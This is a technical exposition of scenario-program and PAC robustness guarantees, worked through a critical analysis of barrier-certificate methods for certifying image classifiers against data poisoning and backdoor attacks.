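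Taheri and colleagues search downwards in this way. Their detailed algorithm starts at the largest radius at which a model in the training data stayed within the accuracy limit. It trains a barrier network and checks it on the scenarios. If the margin is positive, it lowers the radius by a fixed step and tries again with the same scenarios. It then computes ε from N and β as if there had been only one test. With 1,800 scenarios and up to ten radii, the corrected ε would be 0.64% instead of 0.51%, or ε could stay at 0.51% if the stated confidence fell from 99.99% to 99.9%. Taheri and Zamani also look for the largest certified radius in their follow-up, so the same correction applies if they search downwards.

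Dividing β by k is enough only if the scenarios don't influence the certificates. Taheri and colleagues train their barrier networks on separate data, so a failed check changes only the radius. The third network, for example, is the same whichever scenarios caused the first two failures, so the analyst could have trained it in advance. If the analyst adjusted the next network to handle the failing scenarios, that network would need fresh scenarios for its test.

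Lowering the radius can also reduce the number of usable scenarios. Suppose the sizes of the sampled poisonings are spread evenly between zero and the starting radius, and the search ends at three quarters of that radius. Only about 1,350 of the 1,800 scenarios then lie within the certified radius, which raises ε to 0.68%, or to 0.85% with the correction for ten radii.

Testing the radii in increasing order avoids the correction. The analyst fixes all the radii and their certificates beforehand, starts with the smallest radius and stops at the first failure. The analyst can certify a bad radius only if the smallest bad one passes its test. That happens with probability at most β, so the probability of certifying any bad radius is also at most β, however many radii there are. But one unlucky draw at a small radius ends the search, even if larger radii would have passed.

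The order makes no difference if each scenario is a direction in which the perturbation grows, and a perturbation that causes a wrong prediction still causes one as it grows further. Each scenario then has a single breaking point, the size at which the prediction becomes wrong, and a radius passes if it is below the lowest of the N breaking points. Finding that lowest point is a one-variable scenario program, so one application of the theorem covers all radii. Neural networks don't always meet this condition, because a larger perturbation in the same direction can restore the correct prediction.

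## Getting back from samples to the worst case

A PAC guarantee allows exceptions, and an attacker will look for them. One might hope that with enough samples the scenario solution would eventually satisfy the robust constraint anyway. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues rule this out with a small example, which amounts to the following program:

find the largest x between −1 and 1 with x ≤ d for every d between 0 and 1.

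The robust answer is 0, because d can be 0. The scenario answer is min dᵢ, the smallest of the N draws. If P gives no single point positive probability, then for every N, with probability one, the smallest draw is above 0 and the scenario solution violates the robust constraint.

The same thing happens whenever the worst perturbations have probability zero, which is common. In the failing one-dimensional classifier, g reaches its maximum only at d = 1. A uniform draw hits that point with probability zero, so η_N is below the true worst case η*.

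However, the error is small. If P is uniform, the smallest of 999 draws is 0.001 on average, so the solution is too large by about that much. An analyst who could bound this error could correct for it. Kanamori and Takeda therefore studied the worst-case violation, the largest value of f(x, d) over all d when that value is positive. It measures how badly the constraint can fail, whereas the violation probability V(x) measures how often it fails.

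### Bounding the size of the violation

For a given x, let f*(x) be the largest value of f(x, d) over all admissible d. The tail probability of the worst-case violation is

p(x, s) = P[f(x, d) > f*(x) − s],

which is the probability that a random draw comes within s of the worst case. If it is tiny even for a large s, the worst case is an isolated spike that samples will probably miss.

To exclude such spikes, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a uniform bound h(ε), a number such that p(x, s) > ε for every x in X and every s > h(ε). So for any such s, a draw has probability greater than ε of coming within s of the worst case, whatever the decision x.

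Now suppose that x satisfies the chance constraint, so V(x) ≤ ε. If f*(x) is positive, setting s = f*(x) turns the tail probability into P[f(x, d) > 0], which is V(x). If f*(x) were greater than h(ε), this probability would have to be above ε, which is a contradiction. Therefore

f(x, d) ≤ h(ε) for every d in D.

Every solution feasible for the CCP is therefore also feasible for a relaxed RCP, which has h(ε) instead of 0 on the right-hand side. The sample-size theorem guarantees with confidence 1 − β that the scenario solution satisfies the chance constraint, so with the same confidence it violates no constraint by more than h(ε).

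For the margin program, this gives

η* ≤ η_N + h(ε).

If the right-hand side is negative, then with confidence 1 − β the classifier is robust against every perturbation in the ball. This guarantee no longer allows a fraction of the perturbations to be exceptions, and the remaining risk is an unlucky sample.

### Where h(ε) comes from

The samples alone don't determine h(ε). The usual way to obtain it is to assume that f is Lipschitz continuous in d, meaning that f(x, d) changes by at most L times the distance between two perturbations, for every x. The analyst also needs a function φ(r), a lower bound on the probability that a draw lands within r of any given point in D. (Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call this function g, the letter used above for the classifier's margin.) The derivation is short:

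1. Let d* be the worst perturbation for some x.
2. Any d less than r away from d* gives a value of f above f*(x) − Lr.
3. A draw lands that close with probability at least φ(r), so p(x, Lr) ≥ φ(r).
4. Choosing r so that φ(r) = ε gives h(ε) = L·φ⁻¹(ε).

Here φ⁻¹(ε) is the radius at which every ball is sure to have probability at least ε.

The robust version of the one-dimensional classifier has g(d) = −0.5 + 2·max(0, d − 0.8), with a worst case of −0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2. If P is uniform between −1 and 1, a ball of radius r has the least probability when it is centered at either end, where only half of it lies inside the interval. That probability is r/2, so φ(r) = r/2 and h(ε) = 4ε. With 917 draws, ε is 1% at a confidence of 99.99%, and h(ε) is 0.04. Since η_N can't exceed −0.1, η_N + 0.04 is at most −0.06, so the analyst can certify the classifier for every d in the interval.

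Both assumptions can fail. In Calafiore and Campi's example, the required x jumps from 0 to 1,000,000 when u falls to one millionth, so no finite L exists. Using φ requires a bounded D and a distribution that reaches all of it. For Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, Kanamori and Takeda bound the violation only on a ball that contains, for example, 99% of the probability.

### From the violation to the optimal value

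In the margin program, a violation of 0.04 means the optimum is off by 0.04. In other programs, removing a small violation may worsen the objective a lot. To bound this effect, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues assume there is a Slater point, a decision x₀ that satisfies every constraint with some slack. Let m > 0 be the smallest slack, so that f(x₀, d) ≤ −m for every d.

Suppose a decision x violates the constraints by at most γ. We can repair it by moving it part of the way towards x₀. If the new point has weight λ = γ/(γ + m) on x₀ and 1 − λ on x, convexity gives

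f(new point, d) ≤ −λm + (1 − λ)γ = 0.

The new point is therefore feasible for the RCP. The move raises the objective by at most λ(cᵀx₀ − min cᵀx), where the minimum is over X, and λ is at most γ/m. So the repair costs at most γ times the Slater constant

L_SP = (cᵀx₀ − min cᵀx)/m.

With γ = h(ε), the gap between the optimal values of the RCP and the SCP satisfies, with confidence 1 − β,

0 ≤ J_RCP − J_N ≤ min{L_SP·h(ε), max cᵀx − min cᵀx}.

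The lower limit holds for every sample, because the SCP has fewer constraints. The second term in the upper limit is the range of the objective over X. In min-max problems, such as the margin program, the constant is 1, because relaxing every constraint by γ lowers the optimum by exactly γ.

The distance between J_N and the optimum of the CCP has the same upper bound, but drawing more scenarios can tighten the bound only for the RCP, where the analyst can choose a smaller ε as the number of scenarios grows. In the CCP, ε is part of the problem, so more scenarios only raise the confidence.

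### A worked example on the circle

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues test the bound on a problem with a known solution. The decision variables x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the program is to

minimize −x₁ − x₂, subject to x₁ cos d + x₂ sin d ≤ 1 for every angle d from 0 to 2π.

Each angle gives a line tangent to the unit circle, and together the constraints require (x₁, x₂) to lie on or inside the circle. The best point is (1/√2, 1/√2), so J_RCP = −√2 ≈ −1.414.

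If d is uniform, a point at distance ρ > 1 from the origin violates the constraint for angles within arccos(1/ρ) of its direction, which are a fraction arccos(1/ρ)/π of all angles. The chance constraint therefore allows ρ up to 1/cos(πε), which gives J_CCP = −√2/cos(πε) as long as this is above −2. For ε = 0.05, J_CCP is about −1.432.

The general bound needs three quantities:

- **Slater constant:** at x₀ = (0, 0), every constraint has room 1 and the objective is 0, while its minimum over the square is −2. So L_SP = 2.
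- **Lipschitz constant:** the left-hand side changes with d at a rate of at most the length of (x₁, x₂), so L = √2.
- **Ball probability:** angles within r of a given angle have probability r/π, so φ⁻¹(ε) = πε.

The upper limit on the gap is therefore min{2√2πε, 2}. The paper prints "max" here, but its general formula uses "min", and a maximum would never be below 2, the full range of the objective. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.444. With two decision variables, 230 draws are enough for 99.99% confidence.

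The true gap is much smaller. When the scenario solution satisfies the chance constraint, J_N lies between J_CCP and J_RCP, which are 0.018 apart. The bound is about 25 times too large, mainly because it assumes that f falls from its maximum at the steepest possible rate. Here f is flat at the maximum, as smooth functions are at an interior peak, so many draws give values close to the worst. An analyst who knew only L could not rely on this flatness.

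### Skipping the chance constraint

Some of the looseness comes from using the CCP as an intermediate step. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (Wang and Jungers, 2022) avoids this step with a sensitivity analysis of how the optimum changes when the sampled perturbations change. It uses Helly's theorem to show that at most n perturbations determine the optimal value of a feasible RCP with n decision variables, even though the RCP has infinitely many constraints. If the sample contains a draw within r of each of these critical perturbations, replacing them with those draws lowers the optimum by at most L_SP·L·r.

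It remains to bound the chance of missing one. If each ball of radius r has probability at least ε, then N draws miss a given ball with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. By the union bound, the probability of missing at least one of the n balls is at most

n(1 − ε)ᴺ.

This replaces the binomial sum in the sample-size theorem. For ε = 1%, β = 10⁻⁵ and ten decision variables, it requires 1,375 scenarios, compared with 2,942 for the binomial sum. For one variable, the two formulas are identical. The new argument also doesn't require a unique solution or non-degeneracy. In the extended version (*On objective function value performance of the scenario approach under regularity conditions*), Wang and Jungers also drop the requirement of a Slater point for min-max problems.

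The saving comes with a weaker conclusion. The bound through the CCP limits how badly the scenario solution itself can violate a constraint, but the sensitivity bound limits only the gap between the two optimal values. A solution can have nearly the right objective value and still violate a constraint. Wang and Jungers apply their result to an antenna whose five elements need weights that reproduce a target radiation pattern at every angle. They note that the weights from a sampled program can differ dramatically from the robust ones, so they compare objective values instead. The distinction disappears for a certificate fixed in advance, since η is the only variable. If the scenarios also determine the certificate's coefficients, the analyst needs the bound on constraint violation.

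### The price in dimension

All these bounds depend on the distance φ⁻¹(ε). For any given perturbation, the sample is likely to contain a draw within this distance. In high dimensions, the distance shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows.

Suppose the perturbations are uniform on the unit cube in m dimensions, and measure distance by the largest coordinate difference. If the worst perturbation is at a corner, a draw comes within 0.1 of it only if every coordinate falls in the tenth of its range nearest that corner, which has probability 0.1ᵐ. The table shows how many draws the margin program needs to reach this resolution with 99.99% confidence, and how many points a regular grid needs.

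| Dimensions | ε | Random draws | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88 | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 917 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 92,099 | 625 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 9·10¹⁰ | 9,765,625 |

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues say this exponential growth appears inherent in bounding the robust optimum through scenario programs. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also reports exponential growth with the state dimension for certificates that keep a controlled system within a safe region.

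Once the analyst knows L, a grid gives a worst-case bound with complete certainty and fewer points than random sampling (see the grid column), because every perturbation is within 0.1 of a grid point. Random draws leave gaps, so they need more points and still carry a risk β. Random sampling makes sense if the analyst can't choose the perturbations, for instance when they come from recorded noise.

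Extra sampling helps little in Kanamori and Takeda's calculations. One example is a program with ten decision variables, perturbations in a ball of radius 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With 18,779 draws and 99% confidence, the worst-case violation is at most 0.14 if the ball has three dimensions, 0.58 if it has ten and 0.83 if it has twenty. Enforcing a single constraint at the centre of the ball would already limit the violation to 1. In a portfolio problem with twenty uncertain returns, increasing the number of draws from about 40,000 to 3.2 million lowers the bound only from 0.86 to 0.69.

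Kanamori and Takeda also try solving the program with just 1,000 draws and then checking the solution on fresh ones. Each fresh draw takes less computation, since the check only evaluates the constraint. The number of fresh draws needed no longer depends on the number of decision variables, but it still grows with the dimension of the perturbations. Bounding the worst case to within about 0.2 with 99% confidence takes 1,243 draws in three dimensions, 114 million in ten and 1.3·10¹⁵ in twenty. For larger problems, they suggest estimating the distribution of the violations instead, which again gives a probabilistic claim rather than a bound on the worst case.

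For the CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, sampling adds almost nothing to what L already gives. Every perturbation is within δ of the clean image, so a single evaluation gives η* ≤ g(x₀) + Lδ. For the linear classifier, this bound is already the exact worst case. A random draw could improve the general bound only by landing closer than δ to the worst perturbation. If that perturbation is at a corner of the cube, the probability of a draw landing that close is below 10⁻⁹²⁴. The poisoning certificates of Taheri and colleagues, whose state is thousands of model parameters, omit the step from samples back to the worst case.

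### Control systems with few dimensions

Control engineers often work with two or three state variables, where the numbers are manageable. They usually build the correction into the scenario program by requiring

f(x, dᵢ) + γ ≤ 0, with γ = L·φ⁻¹(ε),

at every sampled dᵢ. If this tightened program has a solution, that solution satisfies the original RCP with confidence 1 − β. This also repairs the opening counterexample. With 917 uniform draws and γ = 0.01, the solution is min dᵢ − 0.01, which is at most 0 with 99.99% confidence.

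Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, use the tightened program to design controllers for systems with unknown equations. They divide the state space into small cells and, for each pair of cell and control input, work out which cells the system could reach next. The controller is reliable only if they include every possible transition, so for each pair they simulate random trajectories and fit a bound on how far these can end up from the trajectory that starts at the cell's centre.

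One of their systems is a voltage converter with two state variables. Without disturbances, it requires 1,807 trajectories for each of 80,000 pairs, or about 145 million in total, for an overall confidence of 99%. A violation limit of 1% is enough because the cells are tiny, extending only 0.005 from their centres in both directions, and the correction γ is about 0.002. But smaller cells mean more cells to sample, and Samari and colleagues say the number of cells typically grows exponentially with the state and input dimensions.

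Kazemi and colleagues also compared the method with a PAC method that has no correction. They tested both on a power grid that they had reduced from 30 state variables to three. The goal was to find the states from which a controller can keep the grid's frequency within safe limits and return it to a target range. A method that uses the system's equations found 252,976 such states. The corrected method found 230,760, all of them among those 252,976. The PAC method found 246,424, but 1,079 of them were not among the 252,976. In one of these 1,079 states, the PAC controller chose an input that it classed as safe, but an allowed disturbance took the system out of the region the controller could handle. The correction removed errors of this kind, but the corrected method found about 6% fewer states than the PAC method.

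Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give the example of a filter that detects a cyber intrusion into a power network despite changes in electricity demand. The uncertain quantity is the demand signal, a function of time in an infinite-dimensional space, but a single number between 0 and 1 determines each signal in the family they consider. The effective dimension is therefore one, and h(ε) is only 0.14ε. They use 22,618 scenarios to choose the filter's 55 coefficients and set an alarm threshold 0.0005 above the largest sampled response. With 99% confidence, no demand signal in the family triggers a false alarm.

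Even four uncertain quantities can require more scenarios than software can handle. Altiner, Saoud and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario Convex Programs for Dexterous Manipulation under Modeling Uncertainties*, design a controller for a simulated robot hand with two fingers. For a chance constraint with ε = 50% and a confidence of 99.9%, they need 111 scenarios. To bound the gap to the robust optimum, they fix all but four of the uncertain quantities and accept an error of 0.99 in the optimal value. The formula still requires 111,714 scenarios, but their software could handle only 16,607.

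They also set β to 0.999, which by their theorem means a confidence of 0.1%. A confidence of 99.9% would take more than twice as many scenarios. In their simulations, the controller from the larger sample tracked the desired motion best, including from a starting position where an earlier grid-based design became unstable. But that is a test result, and the theorem doesn't support a worst-case claim for this controller.

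### Knowing the Lipschitz constant

The worst-case claim is only as reliable as L, which has to be an upper bound on how fast the constraint can change anywhere. Kazemi and colleagues estimate L from data. They simulate many pairs of nearby trajectories, record the steepest change in each batch, fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and use the upper end of that distribution as their estimate. They acknowledge that the estimate converges to the true value only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that a controller built directly on it would have no formal guarantee. The same problem affects their correction, since γ is proportional to the estimate. The stated 99% confidence therefore holds only if the estimate of L is high enough.

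*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* suggests a simpler estimate, the steepest change among many random pairs. It correctly describes the result as a lower bound, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. If a model fails only in a very thin region, random pairs will probably miss the steep slope at the region's edge for the same reason that random draws miss the failure. The counterexamples Zhou and colleagues planted were of this kind.

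For a ReLU network, the analyst can calculate a valid L from the weights. Each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and the ReLU function never magnifies it, so the product of these norms bounds the change in the output. The bound is often far too large because the layers rarely all magnify the same difference by the maximum amount. Unlike sampling, this calculation requires access to the weights. Without a justified bound on L, the analyst can report η_N + h(ε) only as a conditional result, valid if the constraint changes no faster than assumed.

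## The full route applied to poisoned training data

A poisoning attack changes a model by altering its training data, so a certificate has to cover every model that training could produce from the altered data. Taheri and colleagues treat training as a dynamical system, so they can use a tool that control engineers developed to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. The work later appeared in a journal as *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam et al., 2026).

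### Training as a dynamical system

The state of the system is the parameter list θ, and each training step updates it using a small batch of examples:

θ(t + 1) = f(θ(t), D^Δ(t)).

Here f is the update rule, and D^Δ(t) is the batch at step t, drawn from a training set that the attacker has changed by Δ. The attacker chooses Δ once, before training starts, and Δ affects every batch that contains an altered example.

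A parameter vector is safe if the model's accuracy on the test set is at most α below that of a model trained on clean data. If the model trained on clean data has 98% accuracy and α is 8 percentage points, the safe vectors are those with at least 90% accuracy. Taheri and colleagues call this 90% threshold the certified accuracy. If no clean data exist, the analyst can set the benchmark manually.

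This definition suits attacks meant to ruin the whole model. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants accuracy on ordinary images to stay high, so that nobody notices the model failing on images with the trigger. If the test images are clean, a backdoor attack or the targeted Bullseye Polytope attack can succeed while the model still counts as safe.

### The three barrier conditions

The barrier certificate B(θ) has to meet three conditions:

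1. B(θ) ≤ 0 for every possible starting point θ.
2. B(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ.
3. If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B(f(θ, D^Δ)) ≤ 0 for every poisoning Δ within the radius.

Training starts at a point where B ≤ 0. By the third condition, no step can lead from a point where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0, so B ≤ 0 still holds when training ends. The second condition therefore implies that the final model is not unsafe. This argument holds for any number of steps and any attack within the radius.

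The first two conditions contradict each other if a starting point is unsafe. An untrained network with ten classes gets about 10% of the test images right, far below a certified accuracy of 90%. Taheri and colleagues argue in their proof that a clean model is equally bad before its first step, so the drop in accuracy is about zero then. But this makes safety depend on the step as well as on θ, so the same random weights are safe at the start and unsafe at the end, while B has only one value for them. If an attack prevented the model from learning anything, θ would stay near its starting point, where B ≤ 0, and the certificate would not detect the failure.

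### Learning the barrier and checking it

Nobody can write down such a function for a realistic network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as B. They train the model N times at different poisoning levels, each time from new random parameters, and measure the final model's accuracy. From each run they take the starting point and the end point, which they label safe or unsafe. The empirical radius is the largest poisoning level at which the final model stays within the accuracy limit.

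The loss for training B adds a penalty wherever B is positive at a starting point, negative at an unsafe end point, or positive one training step after a sampled point with B ≤ 0. A loss of zero means B fits all the sampled points, but this is weak evidence that it will fit new ones. ResNet18, the largest model in the experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and 2,000 runs supply only 4,000 starting and end points. With so many more dimensions than points, even a linear function can usually separate the points any way we like. The evidence therefore has to come from N̂ fresh runs.

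For the check, B stays fixed and the conditions become three constraints on the margin η, each with its indicator factor 1[…]:

q₁ = (B(θ) − η) · 1[θ is a starting point]

q₂ = (−B(θ) − η) · 1[θ is unsafe]

q₃ = (B(f(θ, D^Δ)) − η) · 1[B(θ) ≤ 0]

The RCP, the CCP and the SCP all minimize η, with η ≤ 0, subject to q₁, q₂ and q₃ being at most zero, and the SCP uses only the fresh runs. If the SCP's solution is negative, B passes on all N̂ runs, and the theorem for one variable gives

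ε = 1 − β^(1/N̂).

The size of η means little by itself, because doubling B doubles η without changing what B proves. Its sign does matter. The theorem requires η < 0, but the algorithm also accepts η = 0, so a function B that is zero everywhere would pass, since its training loss and margin are both zero whatever the attack does. The margins in the main results lie between −0.11 and −0.01, so they satisfy the theorem's strict inequality.

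### Radii on three image datasets

The experiments use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). The models are a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network (MLP) and two residual networks (ResNet). The table shows the main results for β = 10⁻⁴, with two accuracy levels for each set-up. The formula gives the ε values.

| Set-up | Share of images poisoned | Fresh runs N̂ | ε | Certified accuracy | Empirical radius | Certified radius |
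|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN, PGD, ℓ∞ | 100% | 1,800 | 0.51% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | | | | 80% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SVHN, ResNet, PGD, ℓ2 | 90% | 700 | 1.31% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| | | | | 60% | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| SVHN, MLP, backdoor, ℓ∞ | 10% | 1,500 | 0.61% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | | | | 60% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, Bullseye Polytope, ℓ2 | 20% | 600 | 1.52% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
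| | | | | 60% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Taheri and colleagues report 0.005, 0.013, 0.006 and 0.015 for the four set-ups, which agrees with the formula. Two values in their appendix do not match it, 0.015 for the 700 SVHN runs and 0.003 for an MNIST experiment with 2,500 runs. For the MNIST experiment the formula gives 0.0037, and reaching 0.003 would take 3,066 runs.

Taheri and colleagues call the certified radii tight because they are between 76% and 93% of the empirical ones. But the empirical radius, which they describe as an optimistic upper bound, is only where the sampled attacks began to succeed. A stronger attack might succeed at half that radius, so a certified radius close to the empirical one may be tight or too large.

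They find that the two radii are closest when accuracy falls smoothly as the poisoning grows, which happens more often with stronger models. Those models also take longer to train, so the experiments on them use fewer fresh runs. One MNIST experiment uses 2,500, while one CIFAR-10 experiment, where ε is 4.5%, uses 200.

The computing times are surprisingly short. The MNIST network in the table took 53 minutes on a laptop, although the method requires 4,000 runs to train the barrier and 1,800 to check it. That would be about half a second per run, even though the network has 1.2 million parameters and every training image undergoes a 40-step attack. The reported time probably leaves out part of the work, or the training runs were very short.

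### The comparison with RAB

Taheri and colleagues compare their radii with those of RAB, a certified defence against backdoor and evasion attacks. RAB uses randomized smoothing, which averages a model's behaviour over many randomly perturbed copies of the training data. The table shows their results for backdoor attacks.

| Dataset and norm | Certified accuracy | Empirical radius | RAB | Taheri and colleagues |
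|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 90% | 0.08 | none | 0.08 |
| | 80% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| | 60% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 80% | 0.09 | none | 0.06 |
| | 60% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 40% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50% | 0.05 | none | 0.04 |
| | 40% | 0.09 | none | 0.07 |
| | 30% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Where RAB certifies anything, the barrier method's radius is 1.4 to 2.4 times as large, but the two radii mean different things. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds the random noise, so the probabilities describe the defender's own procedure and the guarantee can cover every attack of the kind it models. The barrier method's probabilities describe which attacks the analyst sampled, and its guarantee may leave out a share of the attacks. This should make its radii larger, so the table doesn't show that it is the better defence.

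RAB also changes the model, since it certifies the smoothed version. The smoothing noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat, which may be why RAB has no certificate at the highest accuracy levels.

### What "for all perturbations" covers

The main theorem bounds the loss of accuracy by α "for all poisoning perturbations" in the radius, but then qualifies this with a violation probability of at most ε. The proof supports only the qualified version. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which applies scenario programs to neural certificates for control systems, states explicitly that its theorem does not rule out a set of states that violate the conditions.

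The second barrier condition is especially likely to go untested, because unsafe models should be rare within the certified radius. If 0.1% of the MNIST runs end in an unsafe model, there is a 17% chance that none of the 1,800 fresh runs does. Even if B were wrong about every unsafe model, the bound of 0.51% would still be true.

In each experiment, Taheri and colleagues draw all the scenarios from one attack with a fixed share of poisoned images. An experiment with 10% of the images poisoned therefore gives no statistical evidence about poisoning 50% of them, or about other attacks.

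The paper's tables suggest that this matters. The first row certifies 90% accuracy on MNIST up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.13, supposedly for any attack. In the comparison with RAB, accuracy under a backdoor attack on 15% of the images stays at 90% only up to a radius of 0.08. If both experiments use the same network, the first certificate is false. The comparison lists the same optimizer but doesn't name the architecture, so the networks may differ.

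The theorem also assumes that the poisoning levels are independent draws from a single distribution, but Taheri and colleagues describe them as a uniform grid. This mismatch does little harm by itself, because the usual bound still holds for the average failure probability over the grid. If run i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no run fails is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, which is at most (1 − p̄)^N̂, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ.

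But an attacker will rarely choose an average level. If the 1,800 MNIST runs cover the levels up to 0.13 evenly, only about 180 of them use more than 90% of the radius. With 180 runs and no failures, the bound is 5%, about ten times the stated bound. Drawing all the fresh runs at or near the full radius would fix this without requiring more runs. The search over several radii also requires the correction described earlier.

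A bound that holds for every poisoning requires a different kind of method. Sosnin and colleagues compute the exact worst case for very small models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* gives provable bounds for poisoning and backdoor attacks without changing the model or the learning algorithm.

### One training step and a whole run

The third barrier condition concerns a single step, while training takes hundreds or thousands. The number of steps is irrelevant if the condition holds everywhere, but if it may fail somewhere, it matters whether training runs pass through the places where it fails.

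The published algorithm samples only the start and end of each run, so it tests the third condition only for the first step and for one additional step after training ends.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ that starts at 0, training takes 100 steps, and any θ of 50 or more is unsafe. Half of the sampled poisonings raise θ by 1 at every step, so these runs end at 100. The other half raise it by 1 until it reaches 30, where it stays. Let B(θ) = θ − 49.5. The check then finds the following:

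- **Starting points:** B(0) = −49.5, and B = −48.5 after the first step.
- **Safe end points:** B(30) = −19.5, and another step leaves θ where it is.
- **Unsafe end points:** B(100) = 50.5, which is positive, as the second condition requires. The third condition does not apply there.

The margin is −19.5, so the certificate passes on every fresh run, however many there are. Yet half of all runs end in an unsafe model. The certificate misses this because the only violation is the step from 49 to 50, which was not sampled.

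The algorithm would accept this radius because it starts from the largest level at which some training run ended safely. Elsewhere in the paper, Taheri and colleagues define the empirical radius more strictly, so that every sampled run below it must end safely. The stricter definition would rule out the example, but it would do so using the final accuracy of the runs, without any contribution from the barrier.

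Sampling the steps in between helps only if there are enough samples. If the analyst checks one randomly chosen step from each run, the condition in the example fails with probability 0.5%, because half of the runs have one bad step in a hundred. In general, if a random step from a run of k steps violates the condition with probability ε, a run contains kε violations on average. The probability that a run contains at least one violation is therefore at most kε, and in the example it equals this bound, which is 50%.

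One pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images takes 391 steps. With ε = 1.52%, the limit kε is far above 100%, so it does not constrain the failure probability. To bound the failure probability of such a run by 1%, ε would have to be about 0.0026%, which requires roughly 360,000 runs at the same confidence.

It would be better to check every step of every run and use the worst value in each run for the margin. A scenario is then a whole training run, η is still the only variable, and 1,800 runs still give ε = 0.51%. By the induction argument, a run that meets the conditions at every step ends in a safe model. So with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.51% of new runs drawn in the same way would end in an unsafe model.

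### Counting failed runs instead

With this repair, checking the barrier has no statistical advantage over checking the final models. Every run that ends unsafely must break a barrier condition, but a run can break one and still end safely. Counting unsafe endings therefore never gives more failures than checking the barrier, and both methods give the same ε when they find no failures in N̂ runs.

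The direct method also needs fewer runs, because there is no barrier to train. If the analyst fixed the radius in advance, used all 5,800 MNIST runs to count failures, and found none, the bound would be 0.16% instead of 0.51%.

The analyst can also get a margin from the count by recording how much accuracy each final model has lost and taking the largest loss, which solves a scenario program with one variable. With 99.99% confidence from 1,800 runs, at most 0.51% of fresh runs lose more than that. This margin is in percentage points of accuracy, so it is easier to interpret than η.

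It also removes the need for separate certificates for different values of α. Taheri and colleagues certify a radius for each of several accuracy levels and draw a curve through the results. In some plots, the measured accuracy falls below the certified curve. They attribute this to using only ten levels, and in the example they show, using twenty removes the problem.

A barrier could still be useful for other reasons. If someone proved the three conditions for every θ and every Δ, the result would cover all attacks, which no number of runs can do. The value of B might also give a warning during training, before the final accuracy is known. For a physical machine, one-step data may be available when complete runs would be too dangerous or too slow. In the poisoning experiments, however, the analyst trains every model to the end and measures its accuracy to label it.

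### A barrier for random training

In their ICML 2026 paper, Taheri and Zamani add a random term w to the update rule to represent chance in training. The barrier B(θ, t) now depends on the step as well as the parameters. For a run of T steps and a target probability ρ, the conditions are

B(θ, 0) ≤ 1 − ρ for every starting point θ,

B(θ, T) ≥ 1 for every unsafe θ,

E[B(θ⁺, t) | θ] ≤ B(θ, t − 1) for every θ and every poisoning within the radius,

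where θ⁺ is the parameter vector after the next step and E is the average over w. The final model then avoids the unsafe set with probability at least ρ.

The proof is short if B is never negative. The average of B starts at 1 − ρ or less and cannot rise, so it is at most 1 − ρ at the end. Since B is at least 1 for every unsafe model, the probability of an unsafe model can't exceed that average.

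This version resolves the conflict over untrained networks. The condition on unsafe models applies only at step T, so the same random weights can have a low value of B at the start and a high one at the end. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows, if the third condition holds exactly.

It also separates two kinds of failure. If 5% of sampled runs end unsafely, every poisoning may succeed 5% of the time, or 5% of the poisonings may succeed every time. The second case is much worse, because an attacker can look for one of those poisonings and rely on it. A count with one run per poisoning can't distinguish the two cases. The new barrier would guarantee that the attacker succeeds with probability at most 1 − ρ for each poisoning within the radius.

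But the conditions again have to hold for every θ and every poisoning, so Taheri and Zamani check them with a scenario program. There are now three probabilities: ρ for the randomness of training, ε for the scenarios on which the conditions may fail, and β for an unlucky sample. They don't combine into a single number. With ρ = 95% and ε = 0.5%, we can't conclude that at least 94.5% of runs end safely, because training may pass through the states where the third condition fails.

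Even small violations add up. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use a barrier h whose average may rise by up to λ per step. The probability of staying safe for k steps from a state x is then at least

1 − kλ − h(x).

Over 391 steps, a rise of only 0.001 per step lowers the guarantee by 39 percentage points.

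### Guarantees over longer periods

Other researchers have studied when a one-step guarantee extends to many steps. Wu and colleagues, in their one-step paper of December 2025, accept the weakest result so that they can make the fewest assumptions. They observe only pairs of current and next states, without knowing the system's equations or the distribution of its disturbances. Their guarantee has two levels, for states and disturbances, and covers only the next step. A user can apply it at every step, but they note that it doesn't guarantee that every trajectory is safe.

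Most of their results use a barrier that is linear in m coefficients, and they learn these coefficients from the samples. Suppose there are nine coefficients and the goal is to guarantee, with 99.99% confidence, that at least 90% of states each have at least a 90% probability of being safe at the next step. Their scenario bound requires 3,843 samples. A bound based on the VC dimension requires 46,769, but it also covers barriers that are not linear in their coefficients.

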